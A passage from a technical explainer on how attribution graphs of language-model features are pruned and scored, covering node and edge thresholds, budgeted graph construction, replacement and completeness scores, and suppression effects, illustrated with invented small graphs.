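The third column shows what happens if the node rule keeps E. At 0.98, all six edges stay. At 0.95, the direct edge from E to L is removed because the other five account for 95.5% of the total. E remains in the graph through its edge to P.

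An edge's score is the source's share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence. In the full graph, T2 supplies all of Q's input, but the edge between them scores 0.225 because few walks visit Q. The edge from R to L scores 0.5, even though R supplies only half of L's input, because L has more influence. When there are several candidate tokens, the same multiplication gives less weight to unlikely ones.

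Liu and colleagues also prune by cumulative shares in their method for editing facts, but they rank the sources of each target separately. Under their rule, T2 would always survive as a source of Q because it is Q's only source. Every retained feature gets an explanation, however little it matters to the output. Ameisen and colleagues rank all edges together and keep fewer of them, because they explain less influential features in less detail.

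Anyone who implements the pseudocode as written will also lose the signs of the edge weights, because it multiplies the mask of surviving edges by the normalised matrix, which is unsigned. To show which edges suppress their targets, a program has to use the original weights of the surviving edges.

### Nodes without edges

Neither pass checks whether the surviving nodes still connect to the output. A node can rank high even when all of its targets rank low. Suppose one token supplies half of a logit's input through forty features of equal strength. The token has an influence of 0.5, and each feature has an influence of 0.0125. Removing all nodes with an influence below 0.02 keeps the token but deletes all forty features, so the token has no edges left.

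The second pass can also break a path. In the renormalised small graph without E, an edge threshold of 0.3 keeps only the edge from T1 to P, which alone accounts for 38.1% of the total. This leaves a fragment disconnected from the output. That edge ranks first because every walk crosses it, whereas the walks split between two edges when they leave L. A threshold this low would be unusual, but the same thing can happen on minor branches of a large graph at ordinary settings.

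The pseudocode by Ameisen and colleagues has no explicit clean-up step. It passes the surviving edges to a function that builds the final graph, but doesn't specify how that function handles isolated nodes. In a related method, Liu and colleagues remove any node that no longer feeds another node after the edge cut. Removing a node also removes its incoming edges, which can leave the nodes that fed it without outgoing edges, so a program has to repeat the check until there are no more nodes to remove. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* instead keeps only the part of the graph that connects to the target.

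A program that checks only for outgoing edges can keep a feature that still has an edge to the output but has lost all of its inputs. Such a feature looks like a starting point of the computation, as tokens and error nodes really are, but pruning has removed its causes. The program can delete these features too, which makes the graph tidier but removes visible contributions to the output, or it can keep them and mark them as unexplained.

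### What 80% of influence means

A node threshold of 0.8 refers to 80% of the sum of all nodes' influences. A long chain counts once in this sum for each of its nodes, so the threshold does not mean that the pruned graph explains 80% of the logit.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a logit gets 52% of its input along a chain of nine features that starts at one token, and the other 48% through a single feature fed by a second token. The long route has ten nodes with an influence of 0.52 each, for a total of 5.2. The short route has two nodes with 0.48 each, for a total of 0.96. The long route therefore holds 84% of all influence, although it carries only 52% of the logit's input.

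At a threshold of 0.8, the smallest sufficient set is exactly the long route. The pruned graph retains more than 80% of the influence but loses 48% of the logit's input. The pseudocode's rule does worse because it stops after nine of the route's ten nodes. All ten have the same influence, so which one is missing depends on how the program breaks ties when sorting.

The small graph shows a milder version of the same mismatch. P, T1 and R hold 70.1% of the influence, but only 50.6% of the backward walks stay within these nodes. Adding E raises the figures to 81.3% of the influence and 77.5% of the walks. The percentages differ because a walk counts as complete only if every node on it survives, while the node threshold counts each surviving node's influence separately.

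Ameisen and colleagues write that, "very roughly speaking", the thresholds determine what percentage of the total influence on the logits pruning removes. On this reading, the retained nodes account for about 80% of the influence, and the retained edges for about 98% of what remains. Elsewhere they say, without the caveat, that the default settings reduce the behaviour explained by 20%. The example with the long chain shows that the loss can be more than twice as large.

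The 98% threshold applies to the total influence after renormalisation, so the share of the original influence that survives both passes is not the product of the two thresholds, 78.4%. In the small graph, the first cut leaves nodes with a combined influence of 1.681 out of 2.4. Renormalisation raises the total to 2.625, more than before any pruning, because the one-step walk to E is no longer available and all walks have to continue to T1.

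### Where the defaults come from

Ameisen and colleagues set the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98 by hand, to preserve important paths while keeping the graphs small enough to interpret, and they call the choice arbitrary. The values therefore reflect a judgement about how much one person can read, based on the graphs they were studying.

An edge threshold of 0.98 removes most of the edges that remain after node pruning. If the reduction is fivefold, as estimated earlier, four out of five of those edges together account for at most 2% of the total score. If influence is spread more evenly over nodes than over edges, the node threshold has to be lower to remove a similar proportion.

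The example code in the paper by Hanna and colleagues sets the edge threshold to 0.95 instead of the command-line default of 0.98. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also uses 0.95 for edges, with 0.8 for nodes. The lower edge threshold raises the share of the edge score that pruning may discard from 2% to 5%.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses a threshold of 0.95 for features, which typically reduces their number from 600–5,000 to 200–700. The graph doesn't have to be readable at this stage because a program then groups the features into supernodes. The paper's glossary describes influence as signed, but the ranking uses absolute values.

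Some independent evidence on how hard to prune comes from a joint post by researchers from five organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They trained transcoders for GPT-2 with different numbers of active features, then pruned the resulting graphs to different degrees. They compared the graphs by replacement score, the share of influence that reaches the output from input tokens through features and not from error nodes. For a given final size, combining sparse transcoders with moderate pruning gave better graphs than relying entirely on sparse transcoders or pruning very heavily. They recommend training transcoders with about 5–10 times as many active features as the final graph should contain.

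The default settings typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold, which is at the upper end of that range. However, the recommendation is for a ratio between the two sizes, not for a threshold of 0.8. The same threshold can produce different ratios on different prompts, because the reduction depends on how unevenly influence is spread over the nodes.

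## Pruning while the graph is still being built

The two-pass rule needs a complete graph. Building one for a long prompt takes too much compute and memory, because each active feature needs its own backward pass and the matrix of edge weights grows with the square of the number of active features. With Claude 3.5 Haiku's 235 active features per token, a 200-token prompt needs 47,000 passes and a matrix with 2.2 billion entries, or almost 9 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. A 1,000-token prompt needs five times as many passes and 25 times as much memory.

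Programs therefore build only part of the graph and leave out some nodes before they apply any threshold.

### Expanding the most influential nodes first

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph outwards from the output:

1. Run a backward pass from each logit to find its inputs.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, using only the known edges. Features whose own inputs are still unknown count as error nodes, so paths end there.
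3. Expand the k most influential of these features, which means running a backward pass from each to find its inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph has a set number of expanded nodes.

In the small graph with invented numbers, the pass from L finds R with a share of 0.5, P with 0.3, and Q and E with 0.1 each. If k is 1, the program expands R next. P supplies three quarters of R's input, so P's estimate rises to 0.675 and Q's rises to 0.225. The next pass, from P, finds T1 and E. If the program stops here, the graph lacks only T2, whose only edge leads to Q.

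A node's estimated influence can only rise or stay the same as the graph grows. A backward pass from a node finds all of its inputs at once, so each input's share of the influence on that node is final, and later passes only add paths.

The unexpanded features also give an upper limit on the influence of any node the program has missed. A walk backwards from the output stops when it reaches an unexpanded feature, and it would have to pass through one to reach a missing node. In the example, 22.5% of walks stop at Q, so no missing node can have an influence above 0.225, which is T2's true influence.

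Stopping early changes what a node threshold means, because the total influence no longer includes the missing nodes. Without T2, the influences in the small graph add up to 2.175 instead of 2.4. P, T1 and R then account for 77.3% of the total instead of 70.1%, although their own influences are unchanged.

### How the procedure can miss an important node

A node's estimated influence depends on the expanded nodes that it feeds. If all of its influence runs through unexpanded features, the program has no record of the node.

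Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two features supply 20% of a logit's input each, and sixty weak features supply 1% each. All sixty get their entire input from one earlier feature, H, which has no direct edge to the logit. H has an influence of 0.6, more than any other node. But each of the two strong features ends a chain of ten features, all with an influence of 0.2. With k set to 1, the program expands all twenty features in these chains before any of the sixty. If its budget runs out at that point, H never appears in the graph. A node threshold of 0.8 then removes the sixty weak features too, leaving no sign of H in the diagram.

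With a few more passes, the program would have found H. Expanding one of the sixty features reveals H with an estimate of 0.01, and expanding a second raises this to 0.02. H then ranks above the remaining 58, so it is expanded next. The search by Dunefsky and colleagues can't recover this way, because it permanently discards weak paths. The risk of missing a feature like H is greatest when the budget is small and the influence passes through many weak intermediate features. A user can check for this risk by adding up the estimates of all unexpanded features, which come to 0.6 in this example.

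### Limits on logits and features

The expansion starts from the chosen logits. Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer's limits, which stop adding logits at 95% of the probability or ten tokens, and they usually reached 95% first. Limiting the logits saves little computation, because each one needs only one pass while the features need thousands, but it restricts what the graph can explain. If the top ten tokens cover only 60% of the probability, the graph leaves out the tokens that make up the other 40%.

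Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a lower limit in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which traces how language models store and retrieve facts for AI agents. Their graphs include up to five tokens that together cover at least 80% of the probability. In one step, the model compares a new fact with a stored one and answers ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. If it gave UPDATE a probability of 85% and NONE 10%, a graph with the 80% limit would include only UPDATE, and a feature that promotes NONE without affecting UPDATE would have no influence in that graph. With the 95% limit, the graph would include both answers.

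Caps on the number of features remove far more. Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer's default cap of 7,500 feature nodes and periodically recalculated influences to choose which nodes to keep. They considered the excluded nodes unlikely to be important. With this cap, building a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14B. Mao and colleagues kept 4,096 feature nodes, which reduced the matrix to about 30% of its original size, and then pruned with thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges.

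A fixed cap on nodes is stricter for longer prompts. At 235 active features per token, a cap of 7,500 nodes can include every feature of a 31-token prompt but only 16% of the features of a 200-token prompt.

Mao and colleagues partly compensate for this by combining 200 graphs for each memory operation and model and looking for features that recur. A feature that the cap narrowly excludes from one graph can still qualify if it appears in enough of the others. Combining graphs doesn't help with a feature like H if the program misses it in every graph for the same reason.

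Their experiments also suggest that different models need different numbers of features. When Qwen-3 4B was extracting a fact from a conversation, zeroing the ten most recurrent features changed the probability of its answer by 0.70 more than zeroing random features from the same layers. Zeroing a hundred raised the difference only to 0.72, so the first ten accounted for almost all of the effect. In the 8B model, the difference grew from 0.22 with ten features to 0.36 with a hundred. A cap that suits one model may therefore be too strict for another, although these results don't show that the cap of 4,096 features was too low, since a hundred is far below it.

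### A budget of 1,000 backward passes

*DifFRACT* describes a budgeted construction in detail and reports how it affects the size and accuracy of the graphs. Most of its experiments use FLUX.1[schnell], an open-weight diffusion model that turns a text prompt into an image in four denoising steps. In the part of the model that the graphs cover, text and image have separate streams, which exchange information through attention. The text stream has 512 positions and the image stream has 1,024, one for each patch of the image.

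Each graph explains the preactivation of one target feature, such as a feature for red regions, at one position and one denoising step. The target takes the place of the logits. For a target in a late layer, a full graph would need about 10,000 backward passes for the target's direct sources, and more to trace what feeds those sources.

*DifFRACT* instead allows at most 1,000 passes. It starts with the target and ignores any contribution smaller than 0.001. It then scores each unexpanded feature v by

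σ(v) = Σ |A(v→u)| × reach(u)

where the sum runs over the expanded nodes u that v feeds. The reach of the target is 1, and the reach of any other node is its influence on the target through expanded nodes. The program expands the 50 features with the highest scores, recalculates, and repeats until it has used up its passes. This takes about 40 minutes per graph on one H100 GPU, including a set of ablation tests.

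This score differs from the influence estimate of Ameisen and colleagues because it uses the last edge's original size instead of its share of the target's input. Suppose one expanded node has a reach of 0.5 and absolute inputs totalling 4, while another has a reach of 0.1 and absolute inputs totalling 80. A feature that supplies half of the first node's input scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, and one that supplies half of the second node's input scores 40 × 0.1 = 4. Their influences are 0.25 and 0.05, so the less influential feature gets priority. The pruning stage does use normalised influence, but it can't bring back features that the program never expanded.

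When the passes run out, the program folds the unexpanded features into truncation-error nodes, one for each layer, stream and position. The edges from these nodes carry the combined contributions of the features they replace. Separate nodes hold the transcoders' own errors, so a user can tell how much of a target is unexplained because the budget was too small and how much because the transcoders missed part of the computation.

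The program keeps the signs of contributions when it combines them. If two unexpanded features at the same position and layer add +3 and −3 to the same target, the truncation-error node gets no edge to that target, so both effects disappear from the graph.

### Merging positions before pruning

The program next merges all copies of a feature at different positions into one node and adds up their edges. It also merges the error nodes of each type within a layer and stream, and the input nodes within a stream. If the program merged positions before the expansion, a feature that raises the target at one position and lowers it equally at another would seem to have no effect, and the program would never expand it.

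Such cancellations can still hide a feature's effect in the merged graph. Merging can also create new paths. Suppose feature F feeds feature G only at the first position, and G affects the target only at the second. After merging, a path runs from F through G to the target, which adds to F's influence.

*DifFRACT* records where each merged feature was active. In one example, the prompt describes a red house on the left and a blue car on the right. The graph for a "red" feature includes three features for "left" that are active on the words "red house on the left". When the objects swap places, the graph includes three features for "right" instead.

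### Separate rankings for text and images

*DifFRACT* then applies the node threshold of 0.8 and the edge threshold of 0.98 to each stream separately. Text features are concentrated in early layers and image features dominate later ones, so a single ranking could remove all the features of one stream from a layer even if they take part in the computation.

As the image forms, the average share of absolute edge weight that comes from text sources, measured across 20 image-stream targets, falls from 89.9% at the first denoising step to 5.4% at the last. At the last step, a single ranking across both streams could meet its 80% threshold with image nodes alone.

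Keeping 80% of the influence in each stream also keeps at least 80% of the two combined, but it usually takes more nodes than ranking all nodes together. Some of the extra nodes may matter little. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two denoising steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none of 36. Graphs of the late steps still keep enough text nodes to meet the same 80% threshold.

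### How much the graphs shrink and what they lose

The table shows the median size of 86 graphs at each stage.

| Stage | Nodes, image targets | Edges, image targets | Nodes, text targets | Edges, text targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After expansion | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

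Most of the reduction from merging comes from error and input nodes, since the budget already limits the graph to 1,000 expanded features. Pruning then cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by about 10. Ameisen and colleagues report much larger reductions, by factors of 10 for nodes and 500 for edges. Part of the difference is probably because the expansion has already left out most weak features, and *DifFRACT* also exempts error nodes from pruning.

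*DifFRACT* measures the loss by comparing the sum of the edges into the target with the target's preactivation, excluding constant terms. Before pruning, the two differ by an average of 7.9% for image targets and 5.1% for text targets, mainly because the program omits contributions below 0.001. Pruning raises these differences to 12.4% and 9.1%.

This test is lenient because it covers only the edges that lead directly into the target, so it misses any damage further back. Deleted edges with opposite signs can also cancel out, as they did in the small graph. And because truncation-error nodes count towards the sum, a graph can pass with most of its features unexpanded. In the pruned graphs, features supply 84% of the value of text targets but only 46% of the value of image targets. Error nodes of both types supply another 30% for image targets.

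The fixed cut-off of 0.001 may also suit some models better than others. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose features are much weaker, the average error was 60.6% before pruning and 62.3% afterwards. Much of this error is due to the small targets, since even a modest absolute error is large relative to a value below 2.

Despite these losses, the graphs helped find useful features. When asked for "a white stop sign", FLUX.1[schnell] tends to draw a red one. Suppressing a "red" feature together with three sources from its graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images across eight such prompts. Replacing the three sources with features that are often active at the same time as the "red" feature gave 76.7%, not a significant difference. However, suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%. One annotator judged all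 the images.

*DifFRACT* also tested the budget on 30 targets. Raising it from 500 to 1,500 passes increased the rank correlation between influence and measured ablation effects from 0.658 to 0.691, while the average pruned graph grew from 317 to 652 nodes. The budget of 1,000 is a compromise between the two. But the ablation test uses only the 30 most influential features in each graph, so it can't detect a feature that the expansion missed. A more direct test would be to build the complete graph for a small enough input and count how many of its most influential nodes are missing from the budgeted version.

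## Measuring how much of the output a pruned graph still accounts for

The share of total influence that survives pruning can overstate how much a graph explains, because a long chain counts once for each of its nodes. Comparing the outputs of the local replacement model and the original model doesn't help either, because they always match on the prompt being studied. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders miss. The outputs would therefore match even if the transcoders captured nothing. Running the model on transcoder features alone is too strict a test, since a single error can spoil the output.

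Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two softer measures, the replacement score and the completeness score. Both compare the influence from error nodes with the influence from the rest of the graph.

### Calculating the scores

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that originates in tokens:

replacement = token influence / (token influence + error influence)

The replacement score is the probability that a walk backwards from the output ends at a token. In the small graph with invented numbers, the tokens have a total influence of 0.731 and E has 0.269, so the score is 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.269) = 0.73.

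The division matters only when the logit weights don't sum to 1. Otherwise, the score is simply the tokens' total influence.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which compares ways of limiting the number of active features in a transcoder, defines the replacement score as the fraction of path influence from tokens to the output that passes only through non-error nodes. The total has to include paths that start at error nodes. Error nodes have no inputs, so no path from a token can pass through one, and every graph would score 1 if the total counted only paths from tokens.

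The completeness score looks at one node at a time. For each node t that has inputs, take the share e(t) of its input that comes from error nodes. Then average the remainder over all such nodes, weighted by their influence x(t):

completeness = Σ x(t) × (1 − e(t)) / Σ x(t)

As in edge pruning, the weight of a logit is its probability.

| Node | Weight | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
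| L | 1.000 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| P | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.506 |
| R | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Q | 0.225 | 1.00 | 0.225 |
| **Sum** | **2.400** | | **2.131** |

The completeness score is 2.131 / 2.4 = 0.89. The table leaves out tokens and error nodes because they have no inputs to explain. Including them with an error share of zero would count them as fully explained and raise the score to 0.92.

### Why completeness gives partial credit

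Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit", while replacement rewards complete explanations. Suppose every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is. Replacement is 0.9 raised to the number of edges, or 0.81 for two edges and 0.35 for ten. A walk that passes through nine features and then ends at an error node adds nothing to the replacement score, but nine of its ten steps count towards completeness.

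The two scores have an exact relationship. Each step of a walk starts at a node with inputs, so completeness is the share of all steps that do not land on an error node. A walk can land on an error node only once, because it stops there. This gives

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / average number of steps

For the small graph, the formula gives 1 − 0.269 / 2.4 = 0.89, as before.

Completeness can therefore never be lower than replacement, and it rises when walks become longer without becoming more likely to end in an error. Suppose a duplicate of R sits between R and L and gets all of its input from R. Half of the walks are now one step longer, so the average length rises from 2.4 to 2.9 steps and completeness rises from 0.89 to 0.91, even though the duplicate explains nothing new. The replacement score stays at 0.73.

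### Counting pruned nodes as errors

To measure the loss from pruning, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the same scores but count pruned nodes as errors. At a node threshold of 0.8, pruning removes Q and T2 from the small graph. Any walk that reaches Q now stops there and counts as a failure.

Only two walks still end at a token. One goes through P to T1 with a probability of 0.225, and the other goes through R and P to T1 with a probability of 0.281. The replacement score falls from 0.73 to 0.51.

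For completeness, L now gets 0.8 of its input from surviving features, because the 0.1 from Q joins the 0.1 from E. R gets 0.75 from P and loses the 0.25 from Q. P is unchanged at 0.75. Q is no longer a node with inputs to explain, so the weights add up to 2.175:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.675 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 2.175 = 1.681 / 2.175 = 0.77

It makes no difference whether the pruning rule keeps E, since E counts as an error either way.

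This calculation has to use the shares from the full graph. If a program deletes the nodes, renormalises the remaining edges and then calculates the scores, most or all of the loss disappears:

| Graph | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Q and T2 pruned, counted as errors | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Q and T2 deleted, shares renormalised | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Q, T2 and E deleted, shares renormalised | 1.00 | 1.00 |

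In the last row, no error nodes remain for a walk to end at, so an incomplete explanation looks perfect after pruning. Edge pruning needs the renormalised shares but scoring needs the original matrix, so a program that does both in the same run has to keep a copy of the original.

The scores need to count deleted edges as errors too. An edge threshold of 0.85 left only the chain from T1 through P and R to L. If the deleted direct edge from P to L also counts as an error, the chain has a replacement score of 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.28 and a completeness score of 0.62. With renormalised shares, this chain would also score 1.00 on both measures.

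Ameisen and colleagues find that cutting the number of nodes tenfold generally reduces completeness by only 20%, so the 20% loss of explained behaviour they report for the default settings probably refers to completeness. The replacement score may fall much further. In the small graph, pruning Q and T2 lowers completeness by 13% and replacement by 31%. Replacement falls more because a walk that loses one link no longer counts towards it at all.

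### Published scores

For their main comparison, Ameisen and colleagues averaged the scores of unpruned graphs over 260 prompts to their 18-layer research model. The prompts are short passages of pretraining text, such as "arrangement, the optical fiber 104 is optically", which continues with "coupled". The model completed all of them correctly, so the averages are little evidence of how well the graphs explain wrong answers. Replacing per-layer transcoders with cross-layer ones improved the scores most. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

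They plot these averages. The 0.61 and 0.37 in the table below come from two graphs that they offer as representative examples, both for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via". They wrote this prompt while developing the method, and it is not part of the evaluation set. The linked graphs use the default pruning, but it isn't clear whether the scores are for the graphs before or after pruning.

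Other figures come from later work. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, count a feature as explained only if their program has grouped it into a supernode.

| Source | Graphs | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer, one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
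| Ameisen and colleagues | Per-layer, one prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Best of four designs, average of 100 prompts | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma 2 2B, average of 82 graphs | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The two graphs by Ameisen and colleagues have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. If they calculated both scores as defined above, the formula linking them gives an average of 0.39 / 0.20 ≈ 2.0 steps per walk for the cross-layer graph and 0.63 / 0.22 ≈ 2.9 for the per-layer one. The per-layer transcoders miss only slightly more at each step, but their walks have more steps at which they can reach an error. On this prompt, most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage comes from its shorter walks.

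Scores from different papers don't rank transcoders fairly. The transcoders in *CLT-Forge* explain 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, whereas the 10-million-feature transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues has a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The *CLT-Forge* transcoders are less accurate but have higher scores, presumably because the models and prompts differ. Birardi and Paulo's prompts all ask for facts in a few fixed templates, such as the capital of the state containing a given city.

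Even on the same prompts, a higher score can reflect a larger graph. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four designs. One, which uses the JumpReLU activation function, reconstructs the MLPs worst but has the second-highest replacement score. The paper attributes this score to the design having more active features per token (452, compared with 360 or fewer for the others), which gives influence more routes through features. Comparing designs with the same number of active features is more informative. At 360 per token, the replacement score is 0.617 when layers share a budget and 0.577 when each layer has its own.

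### Interpretability, mechanism and hand-picked subgraphs

Both scores count a feature as explained even if no one can say what it represents. The model's own neurons reproduce its MLP outputs exactly, so a graph with every neuron as a node would have no error nodes and would score 1 on both measures, but it would be unreadable. When Ameisen and colleagues compare transcoders with neurons, they set weakly active neurons to zero. They choose the cut-off so that the remaining neurons are about as interpretable, by an automated test, as the features of their smallest transcoders.

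*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) applies both scores to coarser graphs, in which each feature describes a whole turn of a conversation, such as a reply that confidently states a wrong number. A high score for such a graph does not mean the graph can explain the choice of a particular word.

The scores also don't show whether the original model computes its answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could reconstruct its training data perfectly and still have learned a different function. A less faithful graph can even score higher, because shorter paths tend to raise the replacement score even if the original model takes a longer route, as it may in the example with Copenhagen and Denmark. Testing the mechanism requires interventions on the running model.

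An older definition of completeness does involve such interventions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examines the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to name the person who receives an object. It defines a circuit as complete if it performs about as well as the full model after any set of parts is removed from both. This is meant to catch backup mechanisms. If a model has two identical mechanisms and either is sufficient, a circuit with only one of them gives the right output, but removing that one breaks the circuit while the full model still works. The GPT-2 circuit passed with simpler ways of choosing the parts, but a search for the worst case found a gap equal to 87% of the model's original preference for the right name. The completeness score of an attribution graph can't reveal a backup that is inactive on the prompt, because the graph does not include inactive features.

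The scores for a pruned graph also don't apply to the diagram a researcher draws from it. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their hand-picked subgraphs are sufficient, because these often leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that detect a maths problem.

Birardi and Paulo report scores for one such subgraph, for a version of the Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B. A person selected 21 features and grouped them into five supernodes, which gave a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Their program grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, which raised the scores to 0.83 and 0.53 respectively. They then ran the model on prompts about cities in 49 other states, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states with the program's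 groups and for 38 with the hand-picked groups. The 437 additional features raised both scores considerably but made little difference to how often the intervention worked.

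## What influence ranking leaves out and what it overstates

The influence calculation discards the signs of the edges, so a node's score doesn't show whether the node raised or lowered the output. A node can also score highly even when its effects cancel out. Pruning can remove features that share a role because each one scores too low on its own.

### Suppression

In the small graph with invented numbers, Q lowers the logit L directly and also lowers R, which promotes L. Q has an influence of 0.225, and both versions of the node rule remove it at a threshold of 0.8.

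Q's signed total effect on L shows what the graph loses. If the features have no bias and use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive preactivations unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, R would rise from 2 to 3 without Q. R adds 2.5 to L per unit of activation, so it would add 7.5 instead of 5. L would also no longer receive Q's direct −1, so it would be 7.5 + 3 + 1 = 11.5 instead of 8. Q's signed total effect is therefore −3.5, of which −1 is direct and −2.5 goes through R.

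A program can compute this for every node with the same matrix series by dividing each edge by the target's own value instead of the sum of the absolute values. The edge of −1 from Q to R then becomes −0.5. Multiplying the summed series by L's value of 8 gives the signed total effects below. The last column shows how far L falls when a node's value is set to zero, which is how Hanna and colleagues define a feature's total effect.

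| Node | Influence | Signed total effect | Fall in L without the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.675 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| T1 | 0.506 | 7.875 | 7.25 |
| R | 0.500 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| E | 0.269 | 3.625 | 3.625 |
| Q | 0.225 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| T2 | 0.225 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

The signed effects of T1, T2 and E, the graph's starting points, add up to 8, which is the whole logit. The last two columns differ for P and T1 because removing either one switches R off, while the linear calculation lets R go below zero, which a ReLU feature can't do.

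Q and T2 also come last when ranked by the size of their signed effects, so the ranking isn't biased against suppressors. But Q is the only feature that lowers L, and without it, a reader of the pruned graph would have no reason to expect that ablating a feature could raise the logit.

Ranking by absolute value can cause the opposite problem in a different type of circuit, made of whole model components, where edges are scored by their estimated effect on a task. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that choosing edges by absolute score could select too many negative ones, and the resulting circuits matched the full model less well. They therefore reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the strongest positive edges and filled the rest by absolute score.

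On the validation data, a quota for positive edges nearly halved the mismatch with GPT-2 on the task of naming who receives an object, from 0.041 to 0.022. But it increased the mismatch in three of the six combinations of model and task, and the best quota varied between combinations, so it isn't a general solution. The signs of edge scores can also be unstable. When Nikankin and colleagues resampled the GPT-2 data ten times, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others.

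It remains unclear how common suppression is in language models, but it has been counted in models of gene activity in cells. In the main experiment of *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), ablating 120 features produced 52,116 significant effects on later features. In about 20% of these cases, the later feature became more active, which means the ablated feature had been suppressing it. The paper calls these edges "excitatory" because the ablation increased the later feature's activity. Across four experiments, the share of these edges ranged from 11% to 35%.

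Influence ranking also underrates features that successfully suppress wrong answers. The method weights each logit by its token's probability, so the better the suppression works, the less it counts. Lindsey and colleagues describe a GPT-2 feature that is active on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It promotes numbers above 11 and suppresses smaller ones. If the smaller numbers become improbable enough, they get no logit nodes, and the graph shows only the promotion. Measuring each logit relative to the vocabulary average, as Hanna and Ameisen do, recovers some of the suppression, because lowering the logits of many tokens then counts as promoting the rest.

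### Setting negative edges to zero

Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero before normalising. This hides suppression completely and leaves Q and T2 with no influence, so Hanna and Ameisen's rule leaves them out at any threshold. With absolute values, a threshold of 0.95 is enough to keep both under the same rule.

The variant also misses features that help the output by suppressing a suppressor. Suppose T2 adds 4 to Q and a new feature Z adds −2, so Q still has an activation of 2. Without Z, Q would double to 4 and its outgoing edges would double to −2. R would fall to 1, and L would be 2.5 + 3 − 2 + 1 = 4.5. Z therefore contributes 3.5 of L's 8, but the variant assigns it no influence because its only edge is negative.

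### Effects that cancel out

A second invented graph has two tokens, S and K, and one feature, M. S adds 4 to the logit L and is also the only input to M, which subtracts 4 from L. K adds 2, so L is 2. Removing S also switches M off, so L stays at 2.

| Node | Edge to L | Influence | Signed total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | +4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| M | −4 | 0.4 | −4 |
| K | +2 | 0.2 | +2 |

S has the highest influence because 40% of backward walks go straight to it and another 40% reach it through M. It holds 57% of the total influence, and S and M together hold 86%. At a node threshold of 0.8, the pseudocode keeps only S, while Hanna and Ameisen's rule keeps S and M. Both remove K, although L would fall to 0 without K. The pseudocode's rule leaves only an edge of +4 from S to L, which suggests that S explains the output.

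Ranking by unsigned influence is still reasonable, because a ranking by signed effects would put S last and might delete it. Deleting S would hide its direct route to L and leave M without a cause. Both routes are part of the computation, and their balance may be specific to this prompt. If another feature switched M off, L would rise to 6, and S would supply most of that.

Signed effects can also overstate how much removing a node would matter when large inputs nearly cancel. If the edge from Q to R in the first graph were −2.9, R would have an activation of 0.1 and add only 0.25 to L. The signed calculation would still give P an effect of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 through R, but removing P would lower L by only 0.25 through that path.

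A program can prune by influence and then label each surviving node with its signed total effect. High influence with a signed effect near zero indicates that positive and negative paths cancel. The program has to compute the signed effects on the full graph, because after pruning removes M, the effect of S appears to be +4.

### Features that share the work

Ranking features one at a time understates mechanisms that several features share. Suppose eight different features each supply 10% of a logit's input, and ten near-copies of another feature each supply 2%. If only these features are ranked, the first eight reach a threshold of 0.8, so pruning removes all ten near-copies, although together they supply 20%, twice as much as any remaining feature.

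Such groups are common in published graphs. In the acronym prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features on "Digital" that respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features promote the same later features. The group that promotes a D in the right place has six features, while the group for A has only one.

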